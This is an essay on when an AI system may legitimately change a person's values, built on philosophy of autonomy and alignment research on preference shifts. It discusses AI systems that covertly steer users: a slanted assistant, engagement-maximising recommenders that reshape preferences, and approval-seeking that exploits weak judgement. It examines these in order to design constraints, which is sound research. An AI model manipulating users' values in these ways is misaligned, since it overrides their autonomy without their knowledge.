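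People easily confuse the reasons for a value with the process that produced it, because they can cite either when asked why someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation* distinguishes reasons that explain an attitude from reasons that justify it. The assistant's slanted answers would only explain why the person stopped caring about the forest, just as the illness only explained the lost ambition.

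People can also understand a value without sharing it, which the British philosopher Bernard Williams thought important for ethics. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, recounts that Williams had in mind an ethnographer who lives among people of another culture and learns to judge and deliberate as they do, although "these are not his thoughts". People can also find a value reasonable without sharing it. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, cites John Rawls's idea that citizens of a free society hold different moral outlooks and accept this as permanent. The forest's defender may regard neighbours who put jobs first as reasonable and still not want to become like them.

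### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann (2023) argued in *Premise one*, part of a series of online posts, that people's values are malleable. The next post describes three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel attends a concert with a friend and dozes through parts of it. His suspicion that he is missing something valuable, which the philosopher Agnes Callard would call a proleptic reason, leads him to spend several weeks listening closely until he loves the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. Finley starts with no particular view of jazz, but a recommender system shows them many videos about its joys, and within a few weeks they are obsessed.

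Explaining only the new value beforehand would have meant telling all three people the same thing, that they would come to love jazz. The reasons for loving jazz are also the same in each case. Explaining the process would distinguish the cases, because Daniel would hear about his own plan to go to more concerts and Elsa would hear about drugs and coercion.

Finley's case is the least clear, and the verdict on it depends heavily on the rule. Suppose that someone had asked Finley before the first video. Finley is relaxed about acquiring new tastes, dislikes being worked on for money, and knows too little about music to follow an account of what is good in jazz. Their responses might then look like this, where "yes" means that Finley meets the standard:

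| What Finley hears about | Understands | Finds the change reasonable | Agrees | Does not object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new value: a love of jazz | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The reasons: what is good about the music | No | No | No | Yes |
| The process: a feed that promotes whatever keeps Finley watching, because the company profits | Yes | No | No | No |
| The effects: many evenings of videos, then concerts and books | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

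Eight of the sixteen possible rules would permit the change and eight would block it, even though Finley and the feed are the same in every case. A company that could choose its own rule would choose one that requires only that the person understand an explanation of the new value, which almost any influence would satisfy.

No row meets the test of agreement, because Finley has no wish to start loving jazz. Few people wish in advance for a taste they have never thought about. The row on reasons has the opposite problem. Finley has no objection to the account of the music, but only because it means nothing to them. A lack of objection therefore means little unless the person also understands what is being explained.

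### Self-determination and the ability to correct course

Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by how it came about, leaving aside whether the new value is good. Ammann's criterion is how far the person determined the process themselves, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. The cult's methods took that ability from Elsa, even if she freely chose to attend her first meetings. Finley's case falls between these two. Finley watched the videos passively, the system served the company's interests, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa.

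Ammann offers this as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper that makes the same argument, adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes either. According to *Constructive Alignment*, most alignment research asks which values an AI should serve and pays little attention to how people form them.

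The criterion is hard to apply without an explanation, although it does not mention one. The forest's defender could have stopped using the assistant on any day of the year, but had no reason to because they did not know their values were changing. An explanation is also of little use to someone who cannot stop the process. An accurate account of the cult's methods would not help Elsa if she could not leave. An explanation of the process should therefore tell the person whether and how they can stop it.

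One reader objected in the comments on the posts that some changes are like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The person wants to cross, and a better-informed version of them would too, but they cannot correct course once they have started. Such a change seems acceptable, but the criterion classifies it as illegitimate.

Ammann saw the appeal of the example but doubted that each person has a single better-informed self, or that anyone could find out what that self would accept. Ammann also conceded that the criterion forbids some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone peaceful, but accepted this because abandoning legitimacy could lead to much worse outcomes. A duty to explain deals with the bridge more easily, because nobody has trapped a person who was told beforehand that they would not be able to stop and still didn't object.

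Another reader argued that people accept changes in their values whenever they join a new social group. At first they only pretend to share the group's values, but pretending is hard to keep up, so the values become their own. The reader thought this was fine and concluded that it is tricky to say which changes are legitimate. This is a good objection to any general theory of legitimate value change, but it matters less for a rule about AI, because new colleagues seldom set out to change each other and a newcomer can usually see whom they are copying.

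The same reader looked for a better criterion and found a counterexample to each candidate. The first was that a change is illegitimate if something physically interferes with the brain, as heroin does, but antidepressants do this too, and they can help people. The second was that the person must take the drug voluntarily, but they may not know that in their case it will cause schizophrenia. The third was that the person must approve the change in advance. The reader's counterexample was a pill that comes with a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, so a series of approvals could turn a peaceful person into a killer.

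In the last two cases, the person lacks information about effects. The patient does not know what the drug may do, and the pill-taker considers only one pill at a time. Explaining only the process would not help either of them much. They also need to know the likely effects, including the effect on what they will be willing to accept next.

This reader preferred to tolerate a wide range of values and forbid only those outside it. A commenter replied that the limits of the range would be hard to set and that common sense has changed dramatically over the centuries. The proposal would also treat Daniel and Elsa alike, since a love of jazz falls within any sensible range.

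### Reasons the person could reach

If the AI has to explain the reasons for a change, we need an account of what counts as a reason for this person. Williams gave an influential one in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He used the term "subjective motivational set", or S, for everything that can move a person to act, including desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things. He later preferred to say that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them from their S to doing it.

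A sound route does not rest on false beliefs. In one of Williams's examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix it from a bottle that he believes contains gin but that contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to drink what is in the bottle, but he has none. Besides finding the means to an end, people can deliberate by working out how to fit several aims together, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, or imagining what an outcome would be like. Imagination can give them new desires and remove old ones, so S itself can change as they deliberate.

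Williams's test case is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If nothing in his S leads to enlisting, on Williams's view he has no reason to enlist. The family might still say he has one, which would be an "external" reason, independent of his motivations. Williams thought such claims are false or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, for example that things would be better if Owen enlisted. The family might sway Owen with moving rhetoric until he both wanted to enlist and believed he had a reason to, but he would not have come to that desire and belief by considering the matter correctly.

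Under the explanation limit, an AI explaining the reasons for a new value therefore has to start from something the reference self already cares about. It is like an adviser who takes the words "If I were you" seriously, a comparison Williams made for his own approach. Queloz points out that such an adviser needs a far more explicit grasp of the other person's motivations than people need of their own. A manipulator needs the same knowledge, so an AI that can explain reasons well is also well equipped to steer the person.

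The adviser does not have to talk about the person's desires. Queloz argues that people's motivations usually show in what they notice and find important, without their thinking about those motivations. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not treat wanting it to be true as a reason to believe it. The assistant should therefore talk about the cousin's lost job, not the user's desire to help relatives. Queloz also reads Williams as describing where reasons come from, not as giving people a rule for deliberating. Turning Williams's claim into a rule for AI goes beyond what Williams intended.

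There may be good reasons for a person's new view even if those reasons aren't what changed their mind. The forest's defender cares about their cousin, and might have concluded after honest reflection that livelihoods deserve more weight. But they actually reached that view through a year of slanted answers from an AI. If the AI had to explain only the reasons for the view, it could give the ones that honest reflection could have led to and leave out its slanted answers.

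The most serious objection to Williams is that people sometimes come to see a good reason without reasoning their way to it. McDowell, in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), argued that this can happen through something like conversion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Internal vs. External* (2008), he held that a person's reasons depend on what would move them if they were ideally virtuous. Wang Huaping (王华平, 2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External reasons and ethical life"), develops this idea, treating conversion as a different psychological mechanism from deliberation, one that can lead a person to recognise that facts about value in the world give them reasons to act. The man who dislikes immigrants might have no sound way to reason himself into caring about them, and still be right to care once he does.

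Williams allowed for much of this, since he saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. He also thought it sensible to call someone cruel or inconsiderate, and objected only to also calling them irrational. A more practical reply, for a rule about AI, is that someone who has just become a conspiracy theorist may feel that they finally see things as they are, just as someone who has overcome a prejudice does. An AI that can bring about one conversion can probably bring about the other. Even if external reasons exist, the feeling of insight is no evidence that the AI has led someone to them.

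In 1996, Elijah Millgram raised the related difficulty that new experiences, especially unexpected pleasures, may reveal reasons unconnected to anything the person wanted before. A defender of Williams can answer that someone who enjoys jazz on hearing it properly must already have been disposed to enjoy it. Even if that answer saves the theory, the AI would still have to explain the value of an experience to Finley, who has not had it. If the limit always required the AI to explain reasons successfully, it would rule out many harmless changes in taste.

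### How the person would react to the process

John Christman's work on autonomy concerns the process directly. Earlier theories, such as Harry Frankfurt's, concentrated on whether people endorse their own desires. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers it a crucial advance that Christman also takes into account how people acquired them. Christman's original test, from 1991, has three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

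1. they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended
2. this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection
3. the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception

Christman later changed the question to whether the person, on learning how they came to have a trait, would disown it. One example is a woman devoted to a revolutionary cause who discovers that she remains devoted only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, and that she had suppressed the memory. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, she is not autonomous with respect to it. But people can dislike how they acquired a trait and still keep it. Someone might think their upbringing was too strict but be content with the character it gave them.

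The two versions give different results in the forest case. If someone had pointed out in March that the assistant's answers were slanted, the forest's defender would probably have resisted, so the change fails the 1991 test. By December they might reply that every answer was accurate and that they are happy with their view, so the change may pass the later test. Under the later version, the person judges the process after it has already changed them. The 1991 version is closer to the explanation limit, which goes further by having the person judge before the process begins.

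Asking beforehand also avoids a weakness in both tests. In his reply to critics, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that what someone would have said in a hypothetical situation can depend on irrelevant accidents. An AI that plans to promote a change can ask the person directly. The same paper describes someone who loves playing the piano but hates the methods of the teacher who taught them. After the lessons, they can only accept or regret the lessons and the love of playing together, but beforehand they could have asked for a different teacher. If a person objects to the process, the AI should therefore not use it, but it may still offer another way to the same value.

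Christman's later work also supports a modest standard of success. Christman requires that people would not feel alienated from a trait, meaning they would not want to reject it and resist its effects. People can meet this condition without endorsing the trait wholeheartedly. Most people live with some inner conflict, so if autonomy required wholehearted endorsement, few would be autonomous with respect to much of what they value.

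The main difficulty for Christman's approach is that the process may also have shaped the person's reaction to it. A skilful cult could teach Elsa to feel grateful for her training, and she would then hear its full history without complaint. Christman answers that her reaction does not count if it is guaranteed by distorting factors such as drugs, intimidation or an education that gave her little chance to ask questions. This answer works for Elsa, but it is less clear that it covers a year of friendly and accurate conversation, which leaves the person able to reflect but changes what they conclude. Asking the January self avoids the problem, at least for the AI's own influence.

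The limit prevents the AI from adding its own influence without the person's knowledge, but it does not remove other influences. The January self's objections may come from an earlier employer or government. One reader of Ammann's posts remarked that powerful people have always shaped values for their own purposes, for instance by stirring up jingoism, and someone replied that nobody can fully escape their ideological surroundings.

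People also regularly misidentify their own motives, according to psychological research that Christman reviews, and they accept claims that fit their picture of themselves whether or not the evidence supports those claims. Reflection can even do harm. For example, someone may be shaken to learn that their spouse has been reconsidering the marriage, even if the spouse reached a favourable conclusion. Christman replies that people are entitled to speak for their own values because it is up to them which values to adopt, and that they can have this authority without knowing themselves especially well. When an AI drives the change, someone with access to the system and the conversations can also describe the process to the person, who then only has to say whether they mind it and does not have to discover it by introspection.

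Hearing where a value came from may still weaken it unfairly. Queloz describes Williams's worry that people would lose confidence in their moral convictions if they saw them as products of dispositions that could easily have been different. Williams eventually argued that some explanations strengthen people's convictions instead. His account of truthfulness, for example, strengthens people's commitment to it by showing how much else in their lives depends on being truthful. An AI describing a process should therefore not present every outside influence as sinister, since ordinary upbringing would also sound sinister if described that way.

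### The most defensible reading

The explanation limit is easiest to defend if the AI must explain both the process and the effects of a value change, and may go ahead if the reference self understands the explanation and does not object. Arguments by Ammann, Williams and Christman support the separate parts of this rule, though none of them proposes it, and Williams and Christman were not writing about AI.

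An explanation of the effects has to mention the new value, so the AI does not need to explain the value separately. Reasons can be optional if the person's objection is enough to block the change. If understanding alone were enough to allow it, Bob's case would seem to show that an explanation must include reasons, because he could understand how conspiracy theories would win him over and still have no reason to accept the change. Counting objections lets Bob block the change without requiring the AI to explain to Finley what is good about jazz before they have heard much of it. When an AI does offer reasons, they should start from things the person already cares about, as Williams's account implies.

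Requiring people to agree to the change would be too strict, because they would have to want a new value before they had it. But it wouldn't be enough for them to find the change reasonable, since the person defending the forest can respect neighbours who put jobs first and still refuse to become like them.

In January, the assistant would have to tell the person that over the coming year its answers will give more space to livelihoods than to wildlife, and that the person will probably stop minding the loss of the forest and is unlikely to notice. The person would understand this and object, so the assistant would not be allowed to proceed. It could instead offer to go through the best case for each side, and warn that people who do this sometimes come to care less about the forest. The person might accept that risk even if they don't want to care less.

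Silence does not satisfy this standard, because a user who scrolls past a notice without objecting has not understood it. The rule also lets the prejudiced man refuse a change that would make him a better neighbour.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows what is changing the person's values. The company in the forest case may not have noticed the slant, and it cannot explain in January an influence that it discovers only the following year, if at all. The rule can govern changes that an AI or its developer sets out to promote, but it can govern unintended drift only after someone has looked for it and found it.

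## Measuring how hard the explanation is and setting a limit

If an AI has to explain both how it would change a person's values and how this would affect their life, someone must decide how hard that explanation may be. Yudkowsky gave no units for his grades of distance, but his mention of firm steps suggests counting steps of reasoning, and Fred's years-long crash course suggests measuring teaching time. A developer could also measure the share of similar people who can restate the change correctly, or the least effort needed for an accurate explanation that works.

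### Four measures of difficulty

Counting steps works well for Fred and the two boxes, because he needs only one fact, but it works badly when people disagree about what a step is. An ecologist might tell the forest's defender that its beetles have been isolated for so long that they now form a distinct population. To the ecologist this is one step, but someone who has never studied inheritance may need a dozen. Counting also gives easy and hard steps the same weight.

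Counting steps does have one advantage. If the explanation retraces the reasoning behind the AI's prediction, the number of steps gives some idea of how shaky that prediction is. With twenty steps, each 95% certain, and independent mistakes, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 36%. The other three measures don't account for the way the risk of error grows with each step.

Teaching time is easier to record, but it depends on the teacher. A thirty-minute limit would permit more changes in values every time a company released a model that explained things faster, even though the users and the changes themselves were the same. Twenty minutes spent teaching someone what a gene is would also count the same as twenty minutes spent wearing down their resistance.

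A developer could give the explanation to a sample of people similar to the user, instead of timing the user, and count how many can restate the change in their own words. Since people can repeat a sentence without understanding it, the test should also ask them to apply it, for example by predicting what they would say about the building project in December. This is the most direct test of understanding, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 40 out of 50 people succeed, the true share could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The developer also decides who counts as similar, and a high success rate in the sample does not show that this particular user has understood.

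Let E be the set of all accurate explanations of a change, and let c(e) be the time and effort that explanation e requires of the person. The most exact definition of the change's difficulty for a reference self is the lowest c(e) among the explanations in E that meet the chosen standard, or infinity if none does. Nobody can search through every possible explanation, so in practice a developer learns only that the difficulty is no higher than c(e) for the easiest qualifying explanation found so far. This error is fairly safe, since it makes changes look harder than they are and leads the AI to do less. The greater danger is that the easiest explanation will be the one that leaves the most out, so someone other than the AI has to check that it covers both the process and the effects.

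The measure should cover only how hard it is to get the person to understand a change. Whether they object should be recorded separately as a yes or no. If an explanation counted as successful only when the person had no objection, the easiest explanation would be whichever ended their objections fastest, and a more persuasive AI would find every change easier to "explain". Yudkowsky's grades combine understanding and agreement, but elsewhere in the paper he writes that distance increases as the volition becomes less understandable to the present self, without mentioning agreement.

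For most purposes, the best available measure is probably the number of minutes of explanation needed before most people similar to the user can restate the change and apply it.

### People who need longer explanations

All these measures tend to give higher difficulty scores for people with less education. Suppose an AI would like two neighbours to care about the forest's isolated beetles. One used to teach biology and follows the explanation in 15 minutes, while the other left school at fifteen and needs 50. A 30-minute limit would allow the AI to encourage only the former teacher. The other neighbour may be just as good a judge of what matters in life and lack only the vocabulary. People reading in a second language or with a learning disability would face the same barrier.

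The teacher has a different disadvantage. They learn quickly, so more changes fall within the limit and the AI may try to influence them in more ways.

The developer could correct for this by timing each person on a neutral subject of similar complexity. If the neighbour takes three times as long as the teacher to learn how a bill becomes law, the neighbour's limit could be 90 minutes instead of 30. This allows for slow reading but not for gaps in particular subjects, since someone may know a lot about law and nothing about genetics. The developer could instead compare users only with people of similar schooling, but the assistant would then have to sort its users by education, which many would reasonably resent.

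It is simpler to keep the limit and let a neighbour who becomes curious about beetles ask for a lesson of any length, though this helps only people who ask.

### Limits on the size of a change

Some researchers have tried to limit how far people's preferences move, whether or not anyone could explain the change. An early attempt dealt with recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products people see online. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worried that a system trained to maximise long-term engagement would push users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They proposed predicting such shifts before release and penalising the system for them during training.

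They chose two sets of preferences that seemed fairly safe and penalised the system for moving users away from them, rather than trying to define a bad shift. One was the user's initial preferences, which they considered a very crude choice. The other was whatever the user would have come to prefer if the system had shown items at random. To measure how far a user had moved, they took the items the user chose and asked how much the user would have valued them under the safe preferences. If that value is much lower than the user's current one, the user now enjoys things they would not have wanted under the safe preferences.

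Nobody can observe people's preferences directly, so the researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated users. Each number in the table is the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| System | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
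| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system achieved the most engagement by shifting users' preferences until they enjoyed what their original selves considered worthless. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and mostly prevented the shift. It worked nearly as well when the system trained on a model of users learned from records of their past choices, which is all a real company would have.

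The result is encouraging but limited. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that manipulation would benefit the system, and they assumed they knew how users' choices reflect their preferences. They also use "preference" to mean something closer to a momentary taste than to a value. And they warned that a penalty based only on initial preferences would reward a system for keeping people as they are.

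Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran's *Constructive Alignment* extends the idea from recommender systems to AI in general. Their "bounded influence" constraint compares how a person's preferences would develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy. It has these elements:

- θₜ, the person's preferences at step t, which range from passing wants to deep values
- π, the AI's policy, and π₀, the baseline policy
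- d, a measure of the distance between two sets of preferences
- Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀), the gap at step t between the average preferences expected under each policy
- δmax, a cap on the gap at any one step
- B, a total budget for the whole period, which ends at step T

An AI may follow a policy only if both of these conditions hold:

Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every step t

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

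The baseline could be an AI that intervenes as little as possible or, for an AI that teaches, a human tutor. If preferences are represented as a list of numbers, the distance could be ordinary geometric distance. It could also compare how the person would probably act in a fixed situation.

Kanwal and Tran's formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, although they present the cap as a limit on the speed of change. The AI could therefore open the whole permitted gap in one conversation. The budget also counts a lasting gap again at every step. With a budget of 3, an AI that opens a gap of 0.5 and leaves it there uses up the budget in six steps. After that, it can comply only by bringing the person back to the baseline, even if they are happy with the change. Because the test uses averages, an AI that is equally likely to turn someone into a passionate developer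 or a passionate conservationist could have no average effect and pass.

Two of Kanwal and Tran's other constraints concern later endorsement and factual error. The endorsement constraint is D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied that final self would be on looking back, and ε is the dissatisfaction allowed. The factual error constraint is E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ) for every belief b that influences the person's preferences. The AI must not be expected to make any of these beliefs less accurate from one step to the next. Kanwal and Tran apply this only to matters of fact, not to moral disagreements. They add that an AI should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

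The slow shift in the forest case could satisfy the constraints on endorsement and error, because by December the person is content and a year of accurate answers need not have given them any false beliefs. Bounded influence could catch the shift, but only after someone had chosen a baseline, a distance measure, a cap and a budget. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention suits the prevention of manipulation but not cases where a person's existing course involves discrimination, addiction or violence. The man who dislikes immigrants is one such case.

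Researchers can already measure the gap over short periods. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked for up to ten minutes with an AI that acted as a thinking partner, without naming any values or arguing for a side. Afterwards, their reported priorities had moved towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with people who had used a non-interactive AI, a small-to-medium effect of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. A cap of 0.3 points would have ruled out this shift. But the shift had receded by the next task, so it was not a lasting change in values. The study is better evidence that researchers can measure unintended influence than that such influence accumulates.

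The comparison group is essential because people's answers also change without any AI. In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues built a separate model of each participant's choices in each session, and the models' predictions agreed less as time passed. Anyone who compared only a user's January and December answers would attribute such changes to the assistant.

### Three changes scored against a limit

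A large change can be easy to explain. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He had understood beforehand how he would change.

A small change can be much harder to explain. The forest's defender might come to care slightly more about the beetles' genetic distinctness than about the number of species in the forest. They would be almost the same person, but they would need to know some population genetics to understand the change in advance.

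This example uses invented figures to show how the two kinds of limit differ. An AI is considering three changes in the values of the forest's defender, and the reference self is the defender in January. The developer explains each change to people with a similar background and records how many minutes it takes before 80% of them can restate and apply the explanation. The developer also estimates the size of each change on a ten-point scale. The AI may encourage a change if it takes no more than 30 minutes to explain and the defender does not object. If a value the defender might come to hold takes no more than 120 minutes to explain, the AI may base a warning on it.

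| Change | Minutes to explain | Size | May the AI encourage it? | May the AI base a warning on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring less about wild places and more about livelihoods | 5 | 4 | Yes, unless the person objects | Yes |
| Caring slightly more about the beetles' genetic distinctness than about the number of species | 50 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Experiencing the forest as part of oneself, after years of meditation | 600 | 5 | No | No |

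If the developer capped the size of the change at 2 points instead, the first two results would reverse, and the AI could encourage the change about beetles but not the one about livelihoods. The January self's objection would probably block the change about livelihoods under the explanation limit too, but someone who did not object could go through a very large change after a five-minute explanation. This is a good reason to use a size limit as well, at least as a signal that the AI should slow down and ask again.

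The looser limit for warnings follows Yudkowsky's view that a barely comprehensible future wish is a better reason to prevent something than to promote it. In the case of the beetles, the AI could not try to make the person care about genetics, but it could warn that felling the trees would destroy an isolated population they might one day value, and suggest waiting for a survey. If the prediction is wrong, the person has lost only some time, but the cousin who needs a job on the building site may lose a great deal. An AI could also promote a value by repeatedly issuing warnings that favour it. For both reasons, the looser limit should apply only to irreversible acts.

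A sharp limit of 30 minutes gives developers a reason to trim a 31-minute explanation to 29. Yudkowsky suggested something more gradual when he wrote that the force of a wish should weaken with distance. Suppose that the case for encouraging a change loses half its weight with every 10 minutes of explanation, and the case for a warning loses half with every 40. At 50 minutes, the case for encouragement would keep about 3% of its weight and the case for a warning about 42%.

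These rates are as arbitrary as the limits of 30 and 120 minutes. To find better ones, researchers could score how hard it is to explain the influence people already accept from teachers, doctors and friends, and see at what difficulty they start to resent it. Even then, people may reasonably want a stricter limit for a company's AI than for a friend.

### How twenty small steps can pass

Limiting each change does not limit the total change. Suppose a person's outlook changes in twenty steps over several years, and each step takes five minutes to explain to the person once they have taken the earlier ones. Every step is well within a 30-minute limit, but explaining the final outlook to the person as they were at the start might take many hours or be impossible. If the developer updates the reference self after each step, nobody ever explains the whole change to the original self, and the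 total change has no limit.

The person's right to object can fail in the same way. In Scott Alexander's online essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi is offered the pill that comes with a million dollars and makes people slightly more murderous. He might accept five pills, because he could give the money to charity and would trust himself to remain a pacifist at 95% of his original reluctance to kill. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, and he sees little harm in going down to 90%. If every version of Gandhi tolerates a further loss of 5%, he ends up as a killer. He understands each step perfectly, but by the end he has lost the values that would have made him object to the result.

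Gandhi would be safe if he refused even the first pill, but he would forgo a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone could notice. Alexander suggests choosing a limit in advance and creating a strong reason not to exceed it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

It can be impossible to say which step in such a series was the mistake. Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) is a blog post about a chain of improvements to someone's values that ends badly. In the comments, one reader imagined showing the chain to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person can't answer and asks to be made a little smarter, so the AI asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe. Another reader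 thought the very first transition must be forbidden, since people who don't know what they are doing are unlikely to get the first few steps right. A limit measured from a fixed starting point can stop the series without anyone having to show that a particular step was wrong.

### Why explanation costs cannot simply be added

Adding up the minutes it takes to explain each step and limiting the total solves the problem only if explanation times behave like distances. If each step takes five minutes, twenty steps take a hundred, and a limit on the total would stop the series. But explanation times can break two rules that distances in the mathematical sense follow: a distance is the same in both directions, and the direct distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

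The retired biology teacher might need an hour to explain to a newcomer why the beetles matter. The teacher would understand the newcomer's indifference in a moment, having once been indifferent too. An AI subject to the limit could therefore more easily encourage someone to lose a sophisticated interest than to develop one. The main protection against this is the person's objection, since people usually object to losing something they love.

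The time needed to explain a series of changes is also not the sum of the times for each step, because understanding a value is different from holding it. Suppose Finley, who had no particular view of jazz, comes to love swing, then bebop, and then free jazz, which often abandons fixed chords and a regular beat. Each new love might take five minutes to explain to someone who already has the one before. At the beginning, Finley can understand that some people love bebop but does not love it, and so cannot draw on that love to make sense of free jazz. Explaining a love of free jazz to Finley at that point could take far longer than fifteen minutes.

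Adding up the difficulty of explaining each step can also overestimate the difficulty of explaining the whole change. Explaining a hundred of Gandhi's pills one at a time would take hours, but anyone can see in a minute what all hundred would do to him. Since the sum can be too high or too low, finding out how hard the whole change is to explain requires someone to explain it to the original self, or to people like them.

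The sizes of changes are easier to add, because with an ordinary geometric distance, twenty steps of 0.1 points cannot move someone by more than 2 points. Kanwal and Tran's cap is stricter because it compares the person with the baseline, not with how they were one step earlier. If the cap is 0.5 and every step of 0.1 goes in the same direction away from the baseline, the sixth step exceeds it. This protection disappears if the developer recalculates the baseline from the person's latest preferences before each conversation.

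### Drifting and deliberate small steps

People also change a great deal in small steps without any help from AI. Ullmann-Margalit calls this drifting in *Opting*, an earlier, mid-1980s version of her paper. She contrasts it with opting, in which someone knowingly makes an irreversible choice that will transform them. Drifters know they are making decisions but don't see any of them as big. People can see how much those decisions determined together only afterwards. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can become locked into a career or a marriage without ever having definitely decided on it, and cited a study that found the same pattern among lawbreakers.

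The forest's defender made even fewer relevant decisions than a drifter does, since all they decided was what to ask.

Small steps can also protect people. Ullmann-Margalit thinks it is reasonable to break a big decision into smaller ones that can each be undone. A couple might live together before they marry, and an academic might teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. These people try out the life they are considering, and they know what big decision they are working toward. An AI that divides a change into steps should therefore explain, before the first step, where the steps could lead and how the person can reverse them.

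Turning back may still be harder than it looks. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that someone whose deepest beliefs and desires have changed can reverse the decision that changed them. They can give up the post abroad, but they will come home a different person. She also notes that people who opt continue to think about the option they rejected and may judge their lives by it. A drifter may have no such option in mind, but an assistant could provide a similar point of comparison by showing them in December what they wrote about the forest in January.

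### Fixed, periodic and moving reference selves

A fixed reference self prevents changes from accumulating, but after enough years it becomes an absurd standard, as with the teenager judging the forty-year-old. A reference self that moves after every change stays current but sets no overall limit. Personalised assistants already come close to this second approach, since *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes them as aiming to satisfy whatever preferences they currently infer.

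A periodic reference self is a compromise in which the reference date stays fixed for a set time, such as a year, and then moves forward. Shorter intervals allow more change. With a cap of 0.5 points per period, yearly renewal allows up to 5 points of change in ten years, while monthly renewal allows up to 6 points in one year.

Periodic renewal is probably the best of the three for adults, provided that the AI cannot choose when it happens. An arbitrary date such as a birthday is good enough because, like Gandhi's limit of five pills, everyone knows it beforehand. At each renewal, the person should hear everything that has changed since the last one, including changes that seemed too small to mention at the time. They should also be able to read what they said at earlier renewals. Otherwise, ten years of changes that each seemed acceptable could add up to one they would have rejected at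 the start, as a hundred pills would for Gandhi.

Even a full account has a weakness, because the person who hears it has already changed. Developers could reduce this problem by moving the date forward only for changes that came from the rest of the person's life, and continuing to measure the AI's influence from the original date. But this would require them to separate the two. A comparison group can show how much an assistant shifts its users on average, but not how much of one person's change came from the assistant rather than from a new job or a death in the family.

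## Telling explanation from persuasion

The explanation limit is partly circular. In the forest case, it relies on what the person in January thinks of a change that would otherwise happen by December. But the assistant has to explain the change before they can judge it, and half an hour of hearing about rents, the town budget and the cousin's lost job might immediately make them care less about the forest. They would then raise no objection, because the change they were supposed to judge would already have happened. A persuasive enough AI could get any change past the limit this way.

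Recording understanding and objections separately doesn't solve this, because persuasion removes the objection. The developer can't ask for objections before the explanation either, because the person wouldn't yet know what they were objecting to. It would also be wrong to ignore every verdict that an explanation has changed. Fred changed his request when he learned that the diamond was in box B, which is what a good explanation should achieve.

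The problem is smaller if the AI explains only the process and effects of the change, without arguing for the new value. Telling the person that they will probably stop minding the loss of the forest gives them no reason to stop minding. But an AI can also make the effects sound attractive by dwelling on the cousin's new job and barely mentioning the friends the person would lose. And some ideas may be so catching that most people who seriously consider them adopt them for good, so explaining the change would usually also cause it.

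### What happens when an AI searches for approval

Some AI alignment researchers say that a person endorses someone else's opinion if they would adopt it after learning what it is. For example, a patient endorses a doctor's view of an injured knee if the patient would put the chance of recovery at about 80% after hearing that the doctor puts it at 80%. People sometimes endorse things they shouldn't, especially when they are exhausted or drunk.

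An AI should not simply maximise endorsement. To do so, it would learn to predict what people endorse and then search for whatever gets the highest predicted score. A high score can come from good reasoning or from a weakness in people's judgement. The search would not distinguish between the two, and the very highest scores are likely to come from weaknesses.

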